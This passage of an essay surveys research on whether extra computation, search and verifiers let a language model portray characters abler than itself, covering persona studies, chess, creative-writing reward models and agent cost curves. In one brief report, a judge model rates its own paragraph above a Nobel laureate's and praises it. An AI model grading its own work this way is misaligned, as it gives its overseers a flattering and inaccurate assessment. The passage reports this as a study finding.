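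This account explains well how a prompt could bring out ability a model already has, but one anecdote is weak evidence that it happened. The second prompt also gave the model a second attempt. If the model was right 30% of the time with either prompt, it would fail the first time and succeed the second 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). The anecdote also predates ChatGPT. Companies have since trained their chatbots to play a helpful assistant who tries to answer correctly, so a flattering description has less to add.

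Controlled studies have found that giving a model an expert character often makes its answers worse. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested twelve character descriptions, including experts in mathematics, coding and the humanities, on six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no description to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one case, Mistral 7B with no description correctly worked out that two dice have a 35 in 36 chance of totalling at least 3. When given the character of a mathematics expert, it counted nine ways of totalling less than 3, when there is only one.

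Expert characters did better on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that a language model grades out of ten. Long descriptions of the matching expert raised scores by 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science and technology, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. The researchers found that the science expert added no knowledge and mainly laid out its answers in a way the grading model scored more highly. They suggest that a description puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which helps with format and tone but interferes with recalling facts.

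Two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 responded differently. Any of the descriptions raised their scores for reasoning, coding and science. The matching expert helped no more than an unrelated one, so describing a critic could help with a coding problem as much as describing a programmer. Hu and colleagues think that any longer, structured prompt triggers more of the reasoning these models have learned. If so, the answers may have improved because of extra computation rather than the character's expertise.

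The results fit the anecdote if describing a speaker as brilliant helps only when the model would otherwise perform below its ability. A model that merely continues text may need that description to produce its best answer. If a model already answers as accurately as it can, the description adds the task of sounding like an expert.

### Stronger than the players it learned from

A model can also surpass the people it imitates without being asked to. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next move in chess games from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games by players up to a set rating, and received the moves and result as text, without the board or the rules. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. These are Lichess ratings, so they don't exactly match the Elo ratings used in tournaments.

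The improvement depended on low-temperature sampling. A temperature of T raises each move's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the normal setting of 1 changes nothing. Suppose 40% of players would find the right move in a position, and two wrong moves attract 30% each. With T = 0.25, the model finds the right move 61% of the time:

0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 2 × 0.3⁴) ≈ 0.61

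At 0.001, the lowest temperature in the study, the model would play the right move almost every time. Low-temperature sampling is therefore like a majority vote among the players, in which individual blunders cancel out as long as the players don't all make the same ones.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, at the normal temperature, a perfect imitator can't outperform the best player it imitates if every player is equally likely to have supplied each move. Its expected result is then the average of the players' results, which can't exceed the best player's. Most of the improvement at low temperature came from a small share of positions, where one mistake could decide the game.

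The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety in its training games, which makes the players' mistakes less likely to cancel out. The vote also can't select a brilliant move that almost none of the players would consider.

Lowering the temperature takes no extra forward passes, so transcendence is a gain in unaided ability. But if someone wanted the first model to portray a 1000-rated player, its 1500-level chess would make the portrayal inaccurate.

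### An experiment on a brilliant character

No experiment appears to have measured how the ability of a character written to be brilliant changes with the amount of computation. Feng and colleagues varied reasoning but scored role-play rather than ability. Tang and colleagues varied the length of reasoning, but in a single small model and on the same kind of test. Hu's group measured the accuracy of expert characters, but compared descriptions rather than amounts of reasoning. Chess players and mathematical systems have performed better with more time and search, but none of them was simulating a character.

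A suitable experiment would give one model new problems with an exact verifier, such as theorems that Lean can check. The model would attempt every problem as a brilliant mathematician, as an average student, and with no character. A fourth prompt would contain an irrelevant passage the same length as the mathematician's description, to test whether any extra text leads to more reasoning. With each prompt, the model would answer directly, then with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of reasoning, and finally with the best of many attempts.

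The verifier would grade both the solution the model reached in its reasoning and the one the character gave aloud. Comparing the two would reveal whether right answers get lost when the model puts them into the character's words. People who hadn't seen the reasoning would judge the fidelity of the speech. If B is the accuracy of the brilliant mathematician and N the accuracy with no character, the main result would be:

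(B with long reasoning − B direct) − (N with long reasoning − N direct)

A result near zero would mean that the character gains as much from computation as the model does by itself. A negative result would mean that playing the character reduces the gain, and a positive result would mean that the character's description helps the model use the computation better.

The experiment would need about 6,700 problems per condition to detect a difference of 3.6 points, the size of the smaller loss on MMLU, at three standard errors. This assumes that accuracy is around 60% in each of the four conditions and that each condition uses its own problems. Giving every condition the same problems would reduce the number needed.

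Asking a model to simulate an average student would test whether it can hold back abilities the student lacks. The simulated student should keep failing hard problems however long the model reasons. If the student starts proving research-level theorems after the model has reasoned for 100,000 tokens, the extra computation has made the character abler but the portrayal less accurate.

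## What if no one can check the result, as in fiction?

The proof checker Lean can verify a fictional mathematician's proof, but no program can confirm that a courtier's reply is witty or that an old queen's advice is wise. When best-of-n sampling or search is used for fiction, someone has to judge the candidates by taste.

Expert judgements of writing are expensive to collect. For *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu paid professional writers $100 each to rank ten sets of three short texts, with three writers ranking each set. At that rate, having three writers rank a draft and twenty edited versions of it would cost about $210 for a single passage. For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), Li, Lei and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba had professional screenwriters compare more than 4,000 pairs of stories. They needed more, so they added pairs on which several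 language models agreed. The verifier they trained matched human judgements 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

An ordinary language model is a cheaper but unreliable judge. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the screenwriters' pairs in both orders, it agreed with them both times on only about a third of the pairs, compared with a quarter for random guessing. In an example from Chakrabarty and colleagues, a model chose its own paragraph over one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux and described its own as clear and emotionally deep.

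### Choosing among twenty edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a verifier, also called a reward model, on expert writers' edits of text by language models. The writers had edited 1,282 passages of 150 to 400 words, each scored for quality from 1 to 10 before and after editing. An edit records a preference, because the writer presumably thought the new version was better. The verifier learned from 1,000 pairs of original and edited passages to pick the better version and to predict the scores.

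The researchers tested it on 4,729 pairs of texts from five collections. On average, it picked the text that people had preferred 74.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3 and 40.9% for GPT-4o. They also tried Pangram, a program that only detects AI-written text:

| Texts in each pair | Verifier | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing and AI writing | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Longer stories by people and models | 80.6% | 72.6% |
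| AI drafts and experts' edits of them | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Two pieces of human writing | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Chatbot answers, with votes from the public | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 65.0% |

Pangram, which detects AI-written text and doesn't measure quality, scored within ten points of the verifier because the human text was usually preferred. The verifier's advantage on edited drafts and on pairs of human texts is better evidence that it had learned something about good prose, although it could not predict the public's votes.

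The researchers trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to edit as the experts had, by finding weak phrases such as clichés and rewriting them. The original models wrote 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and the trained versions produced twenty edits of each. The system discarded any edit that the verifier scored below its first draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the first draft, a random edit from those left, and the highest-scoring edit.

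The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best. The random edit averaged 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. Choosing the edit by score therefore accounted for 0.51 of the 0.68 improvement over the first draft, and picking an edit at random would have given the other 0.17. Part of that 0.17 also came from selection, because the random edits were ones the verifier had already scored above the first draft.

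The verifier's scores matched the writers' preferences 66% of the time. Writers preferred the higher-scoring of two versions only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, but 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart.

A simple model shows how much a judge like this can gain from twenty drafts. Suppose that quality and score are both normally distributed and have correlation ρ. The verifier then ranks a random pair correctly with probability:

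P(correct) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A success rate of 66% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48. The best of twenty drafts is on average 1.87 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the verifier's choice gains 0.48 of that:

0.48 × 1.87 ≈ 0.90

A perfect judge would gain almost as much (0.85) from just three drafts. The verifier may be somewhat better than this suggests, because some of its disagreements with the writers come from the writers disagreeing among themselves.

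Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that the improved text was still nowhere near expert quality. This view rests partly on the verifier's own scores, because the nine writers never compared the text with human prose. The researchers retrained the verifier with 180 passages of human writing, scoring those by award-winning authors 10 and those by graduate writing students 7.5. When models had only a 30-word description of what to write, their median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6, compared with 8.9 for award-winning authors. With detailed descriptions, the best models scored about 7, and students who wrote from the same descriptions scored 8.6. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers had trained the verifier to score such writers highly. It also predates the current models.

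### Choosing among whole stories

A paragraph can be well written even if the story's ending makes no sense. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether verifiers could judge whole stories. Each of the 1,133 test items has a premise and four stories, and the verifier must pick the one people preferred. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best existing judge, GPT-4o, was right 66.3% of the time, and a new verifier based on the small model Qwen3-8B reached 75.0%.

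The verifier trained on expert edits scored only 24.0%, no better than guessing. It was trained on short passages, so it had little chance to learn about plots. The way Xia and colleagues chose the correct answers may also have lowered its score. Four language models scored the AI-written stories, and people then checked the resulting rankings, ranking the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. This method favours judges whose taste resembles a language model's. But existing judges did much worse on the items where a person wrote the preferred story and models wrote the other three.

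To train the new verifier, Xia and colleagues collected about 100,000 pairs of stories without paying experts to compare them. About 6,000 pairs came from readership figures on a Chinese literary website. For another 30,000, a language model made a human-written story worse, for example by changing only its ending, and the original counted as the better version. For 10,000 more, two models continued the same story, but only one was shown the human author's continuation. A language model labelled the rest.

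The researchers then used the verifier to select stories. Llama 3.1 70B wrote sixteen stories for each of about a hundred premises. Two people independently ranked each set of sixteen, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. Each verifier picked one story per premise, and the researchers compared the picks by their place in the human ranking. The new verifier made the worse choice in fewer than 30% of these comparisons. This shows that it chooses better than its rivals, but not how much its choice improves on a single story. An author would want that figure when deciding whether to write sixteen drafts.

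### Does a model judge the way it writes?

Training makes models' writing more predictable. If it also taught them to prefer predictable writing, a model choosing among its own drafts would reject the most original ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. At each stage of training, the models wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

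As feared, the stories became more predictable after this training. Measured by an outside model, the OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token, and the Zephyr models' were 24% to 25% less surprising. The trained judges' preference for the more predictable of two stories grew by less than one percentage point, but because the study used only ten prompts, it could have missed an increase of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most.

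Training made the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to which story came first, and much worse at judging creativity. When asked which text was "more creative", none of the five trained judges reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order, and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. All five passed the same test when asked which text was "better". Larger models may not have this weakness, but an author using a model as a judge could check by including a scrambled draft.

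### Blind comparisons with human fiction

People can also compare AI writing with human writing without knowing which is which. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from leading graduate writing programmes, compete with language models at imitating fifty well-known authors. The writers and models were given twenty samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in an excerpt of 200 to 450 words. The writers had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one excerpt per author, with no drafts to choose from.

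The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the books of thirty living authors, one author at a time. The same writers judged the results, though never their own work, as did 131 members of the public. The table gives the share of pairs in which most judges preferred the AI excerpt:

| Question | Judges | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Writers | 17.3% | 62.2% |
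| Which is better written? | Public | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Writers | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Public | 47.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning raised the model's unaided ability, so this improvement didn't come from extra drafts or longer reasoning. One of the writers said that AI can produce polished work on the first attempt, while his own takes a lot of revision. The result covers only short excerpts for which the researchers had supplied the content, so the models had to come up with the wording but not the plot or the clever idea.

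In another study, *Bot or not*, by Deena Weisberg of Villanova University and other researchers, people rated complete AI-generated stories as better and more absorbing than human ones. They were no better than chance at telling which were which, and self-described fiction experts did no better than the rest. According to *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, the published version had 1,682 readers and six stories: three by human authors and three that AI generated from those. The AI therefore started from a human author's story, as it had in the imitation experiment.

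People also gave a story higher ratings when researchers told them that a person had written it. According to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), the highest ratings went to AI stories falsely labelled as human-written. In a smaller experiment, *Know Your Author* (2026), stories averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with none, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that some authors have lost book deals after accusations of using AI.

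Even famous, experienced authors can lose to AI in very short fiction. In 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words, some by AI and the others by himself, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers couldn't reliably tell them apart and preferred the AI ones. Lawrence (2025) expected human authors to win every contest between 20,000-word novellas, but he had no way to run that test.

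Longer stories require more choices about structure, which models make differently from people. *StoryScope* (2026) found that AI stories state their themes more openly, keep to a single line of events and leave fewer loose ends. A human author might begin a mystery at the funeral and work back through several decades, while a model tends to go straight from the first clue to the solution.

These comparisons measure AI writing against human writing, but none tested both a single AI draft and the best of many against the same human text. Only the nine writers' rankings of edits measure what selection adds.

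### An editor and a score

An author's editor does the same job as a learned verifier, but reads far fewer drafts and gives more detailed feedback on each. A verifier can score ten thousand versions of a speech overnight, though a score doesn't show which sentence is at fault. An editor might read only two versions, but can tell the author that the queen would never threaten her own brother, or that the speech belongs three chapters later. Editors can also ask what the author is trying to do, while a verifier applies the preferences it learned in training to every book.

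*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence that comments are more useful than scores. Ye and Benton used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word stories. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert, critiquing each story and scoring it out of 100. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points, but required a very large number of critiques. When another copy of Qwen3-8B did the scoring during training instead, the expert's scores rose by only about 3 points, or 8% of that gain, before over-optimisation made the stories worse.

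The researchers then trained the weaker judge on the expert's critiques, adding new ones as the writer changed. This achieved about 80% of the gain with up to a twentieth as many critiques. A judge trained only on the expert's scores was much easier for the writer to exploit. Because the expert was a language model, the experiment measures how well one model can learn another's taste, which human readers might not share.

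Test readers can report how they reacted to a book, and an author can count those reactions without trusting anyone's literary judgement. If nine of twelve readers name the murderer by the second chapter of a mystery, the author learns that the murderer is easy to guess. The author can also count how many readers laughed at a joke.

### Recognising wit and wisdom

Most people can laugh at a joke they could never have written. Because recognising wit is easier than producing it, an author with an ordinary sense of humour can make a character wittier by writing fifty replies and keeping the funniest. The replies need to be good as well as different. When Nik Khah and Bahreini raised the sampling temperature to get less predictable stories from Zephyr, some became incoherent. In one, a river is on a map and, in the next line, missing from it. They read eight pairs of stories without knowing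 which story came from which setting, and found the more predictable one more creative in six of them.

Wisdom is harder to recognise. Suppose the queen must decide whether to pardon a rebel lord, and the author has twenty drafts of her reasoning. Because the author also decides what the lord does next, readers can't use the plot to tell which decision is wisest and have to judge the reasoning itself.

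Readers of fiction can sometimes check the result. If a queen points out that hanging a lord would make his more dangerous son the heir, readers who hadn't thought of the son can still see that she is right. Her point is like Gauss's trick for adding the numbers from 1 to 100, which is hard to invent but easy to follow. More time and drafts can help an author find such points, making the character wiser than the author was at first.

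But wisdom often means giving the right weight to considerations everyone already knows. A reader who would weigh them differently may think the queen in the story is wrong. A weak chess player may likewise fail to see why a grandmaster's quiet move is good, but the rest of the game will show who was right. Ye and Benton distinguish tasks where expert judgement is scarce from tasks that are too hard for any person to judge. Money and better verifiers can help with scarcity, but if nobody can recognise the wisest speech, there are no correct preferences for a verifier to learn from.

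Agreement among judges doesn't solve this problem. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, agreement about writing quality ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 among writers and never exceeded 0.22 among the public, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The writers may have agreed more because they are more perceptive, or because they learned the same preferences on similar courses. Several lost confidence in their own taste after learning that they had often preferred AI excerpts. One admitted that they had looked mainly for readability and might have chosen the easier text over the more unusual one.

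People's agreement with advice is also weak evidence that it is good. *A moral Turing test*, a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, asked participants to read justifications for moral and other choices, some written by people and some by language models. Participants identified the source more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. They also rated how far they agreed with each justification. Those ratings measure how persuasive participants found the justification, not whether the choice was wise.

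Choosing drafts by popular preference may therefore make a character easier to agree with rather than wiser. Members of the public in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment mostly praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow, and one complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences. If such readers choose the queen's speech, they will probably pick a clear and moving one, and the nineteen they reject could include a strange or difficult speech with better advice.

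## How far can extra computation go?

In principle, there is no limit to how far extra computation can go. Anyone who can follow instructions can carry out an algorithm with pencil and paper, including one that plays much better chess than they do. In 1952, Alan Turing played his colleague Alick Glennie by working through his own chess program by hand. Each move took him about half an hour, and the program lost. A program strong enough to beat Glennie would have taken longer, but Turing could have performed every operation in it.

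The difficulty is the amount of work. Suppose a program examines a million positions before it chooses a move, and a person needs ten minutes to work through each one:

1,000,000 × 10 minutes = 10,000,000 minutes ≈ 19 years

Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. A person who spent ten minutes on each position, without sleeping, would need roughly 680,000 years to match three minutes of its search for a single move. Working through a language model by hand is also hopeless. A model with 8 billion adjustable connections needs about 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token, so at ten seconds per operation, the first token of a character's reply would take about 5,000 years.

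An author who lived long enough to carry out Deep Blue's chess program by hand could give a fictional champion brilliant moves. The author would still play no better without the program, and might not understand why its moves were good. So an author's own intelligence doesn't limit the answers they can write down if they have the right instructions. Deep Blue's engineers wrote such instructions for chess. Nobody has written them for producing a wise queen's advice, so even a novelist with unlimited patience would have none to follow.

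With an exact verifier and unlimited computation, even a crude search can find a proof. A program could write out every possible string of tokens in order of length and submit each one to Lean, and it would eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one. But there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of just 100 tokens, so this search would take far too long to be useful. The practical question is how much ability a feasible amount of computation adds.

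### Trading training for thinking

One way to value inference-time computation is to measure how much training it can replace. Andy Jones did this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained many AlphaZero-style programs and let them search for different lengths of time. A program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well, until there was no search left to remove.

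Training costs money once, while search costs money on every move. Suppose that training costs $1 million and search costs one cent a move. Training ten times as much would add $9 million and save about 0.93 cents a move, so it would pay for itself only after almost a billion moves. More training therefore makes sense for a company with a billion questions to answer, but a novelist who needs one deduction is better off using search.

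How much training a language model's extra computation at inference can replace varies. In 2023 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that, for several techniques, roughly ten times as much computation at inference could replace roughly ten times as much training. Where answers were easy to check, repeated sampling could replace much more training than that, but at a worse rate. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord used charts that OpenAI had published for its model o1 to estimate that reasoning models needed about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computation at inference.

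Such rates also depend on how a test lets a model use its computation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out that when extra computation doesn't help, either the model has reached its limit or the test has prevented it from using the computation well. For example, a model that may submit only one answer can't benefit from a second attempt. They recommend reporting a curve of scores at different computation budgets instead of a single score.

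### What a straight line costs

Researchers usually draw these curves with cost on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the cost by the same factor. The points often fall close to a straight line, which means that each further gain of the same size costs many times more than the last, even though the line looks like steady progress.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, quotes an example in a note on how to measure ability. AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, solved almost no problems in one attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. This is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with n as the number of attempts:

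score ≈ 5 × log₁₀ n percentage points

If each attempt cost one cent, the bill would be:

| Attempts | Cost | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | 30% |
| 1,000,000,000 | $10 million | 45%, if the line continues |

The first 15 points cost $10, the next 15 cost $9,990, and another 15 would cost almost $10 million. An extra dollar adds about a fifth of a point after $10 of spending, but only about a five-thousandth of a point after $10,000.

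Paying for more computation can still make sense, because the last few percentage points of reliability may be worth more than the first. METR notes that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth much more than raising it from 40% to 45%. Someone who wants a proof of one famous theorem may also pay a great deal for a slightly better chance of getting it.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) used a METR chart to estimate what it costs to have an AI agent do work that would take a person an hour. The chart plots spending against a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. At their most economical, the models cost from 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

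The price rose steeply as the tasks got longer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. Ord placed the start of each model's plateau at the point where 10% more spending lengthened the tasks by only 1%. If T is the task length and C the cost, this means:

T ∝ C^(1/10)

At that rate, doubling the length of the tasks would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much money. Ord suspected that the prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high, and all these models are now old. But his general point still holds. When a model is near its plateau, switching to a better one is usually a cheaper way to improve than spending more on the same one. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that newer models gained mainly by completing more tasks, and more reliably, rather than by using less computation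 on the same tasks.

### People and agents on the same budget

People have historically made better use of long time budgets than AI agents. In 2024 Wijk and colleagues compared the two on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the human participants could use language models, so the comparison was partly between agents and people with AI help.

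In July 2026 METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget above which people outperform it. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated very roughly that people needed $2,500 of labour to make the training 1% faster. Six AI agents also worked on the problem, starting from a record set in March. When METR retested the results, the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation in the timings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but people were the better investment for budgets above about $3,000.

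An agent that does better than a person for $1,000 may not achieve twice the gain if it is run twice. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement is like someone who can reach only the lower branches. It finds most of those improvements quickly, which leaves little for a second run.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

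The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. As of January, METR (2026) had measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*) calculated that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would change the doubling time by less than 10%. For a 27-hour horizon, that gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours.

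Models still did worse where the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review* on two such tests. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. An author does something similar to this grading when choosing the wisest of twenty speeches.

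A person and a model can also work together under a time limit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to speed up a training program, working with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. An author might likewise save more time by switching to a better model than by working faster, although the pilot covered only one programming task.

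### What longer reasoning can't supply

More computation won't help much if the model almost never produces the right idea, and correlated samples and verifier errors reduce the benefit further.

Reasoning also can't supply a missing fact. Conan Doyle worked out that a man who vanished from a London hotel had gone to Scotland, but only because he knew when the night expresses left. A model without the timetable could reason for a million tokens and still have to guess. If it could look up the timetable, it might need only a few dozen.

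A model can also lose facts when it reasons at length. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When its notes exceed that limit, the system has to summarise or delete some of them. If the summary of a mystery leaves out the locked window, the model can't have the detective use that clue later, however long it thinks.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested what reasoning adds on 544 questions that people find easy. They built the questions from ones that at least one model had got wrong, and arranged them in groups of four close variants. In their strictest test, a model passes a group only if it answers every variant correctly four times, so a single mistake in sixteen answers fails the whole group. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed these shares of the groups at two settings for how much it reasons:

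| Questions | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and symbols | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| All groups | 63.1% | 80.5% |

Extra reasoning added 42.4 points in mathematics and 3.1 in vision. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The gain in vision was probably small because the model reasons about what its network has extracted from the picture. If the network hasn't detected the steam above one mug, any further reasoning will start from the wrong count.

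This would seriously handicap a model playing Sherlock Holmes from photographs. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on questions that require intuition about images. Errors of perception made up 53%, and errors in inferring what the picture didn't show, such as a past event or a motive, made up 41%. Only 5% were errors of logic. The most common single mistake was missing the decisive visual clue.

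Where reasoning did help on the First Exam, it mainly made models more consistent. At either setting, a model almost always got at least one of the sixteen answers right, so it had some ability to answer nearly every group. Even a model that is right 99% of the time has only an 85% chance of getting sixteen answers right in a row. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 8.0% of the groups with no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort. Low effort was enough for 78% of that improvement. Raising Gemini 4 Neon's reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest made no measurable difference.

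Smaller models sometimes reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model had written the right result in its working before giving a different one. A model playing a detective could likewise identify the culprit in its private reasoning and then accuse someone else.

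### Training on the results of search

A model can learn from its own searches and later find in one attempt what once took thousands. AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Suppose its network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. After 1,000 cycles of search, the program has visited the first move 250 times, the second 700 times and the third 50 times. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards 25%, 70% and 5%, and its estimate of the chance of winning towards the actual result of the game. The next search starts from a better network and finds better moves in the same time. After millions of games, the network could play strongly without search, although search still made it much stronger.

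The STaR method applies the same idea to language model reasoning. Niu and colleagues call the general approach training-time amortization. The system does the search once, during training, and every later answer benefits from it. Human authors improve similarly, so a novelist who has spent twenty years rewriting dialogue probably writes a better first draft than a beginner.

The system needs a way to tell which attempts to learn from. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes several. STaR compares each attempt with a known answer, and Absolute Zero runs the model's programs to see what they do. TTRL rewards the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. This works without outside information, but the majority becomes less reliable as the problems get harder.

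The model also has to succeed occasionally. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a batch of sixteen attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success, so most batches would contain nothing to reward. Some systems therefore drop problems that a model always fails, along with those it always solves. As the model improves, it starts to solve some problems it used to always fail, and these become useful for training.

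The baseline for measuring what reasoning adds changes as models improve. On Humanity's First Exam, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna averaged 1,545 reasoning tokens per answer and passed 25.6% of the groups, while the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra used 204 and passed 92.4%. Luna's extra reasoning did not come close to making up for the difference between the models. An estimate of how far computation can raise a character above a model's unaided ability applies only to that model and may be out of date within months.

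The baseline probably rises faster for some kinds of character than for others. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up around 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. A model writing a fictional mathematician can benefit from training in which a checker verified proofs, but no comparable checker exists for a witty character's remarks.

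### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones easier to sample. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared the coverage of models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given enough attempts.

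Two invented problems show how this can happen. The original model solves the first problem 2% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 50% but lowers the second to zero, because the model now always tries the approach that suits the first problem. The trained model is far better on average with a single attempt at each problem, but with 500 attempts at each, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

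Other evidence supports this. Li and colleagues review studies in which training on a small set of examples greatly improved a model's reasoning. This seems to work only if the model already has the skill. Karan and Du's resampling method, which involves no training, brought one model close to the results of reinforcement learning on one set of mathematics problems, but it helped another model much less on harder problems.

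Critics of this view replied that lucky guesses at the final answer can inflate the original model's coverage. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also sound, and found that the trained models then kept their advantage. Liu and colleagues (2025), at Nvidia, trained a small model for much longer than usual, and it learned to solve some puzzles that the original model had failed on every attempt.

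Failing on every attempt doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, since the next attempt might succeed. A language model gives almost every token some probability, so it could in principle write any proof. By that standard, training could never add an ability. Similarly, a person could handle any chess position by working through a chess program by hand for a few hundred thousand years. Asking whether training adds abilities therefore only makes sense with a limit on the number of attempts, and the answer depends on that limit.

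It also depends on how long the solution is. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, and the original model gets each one right 90% of the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof in one attempt is:

0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶

If training raises the rate to 99.9% per step, the chance of completing the whole proof rises from almost zero to 37%, even though the training has only made the model more likely to choose steps it already preferred. Yue and colleagues could give the original models enough attempts to catch up because the solutions in their tests were fairly short. For a proof of this length, the original model would need more attempts than all the computers in the world could make.

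## Whose brilliance is it: the model's, the character's or the whole system's?

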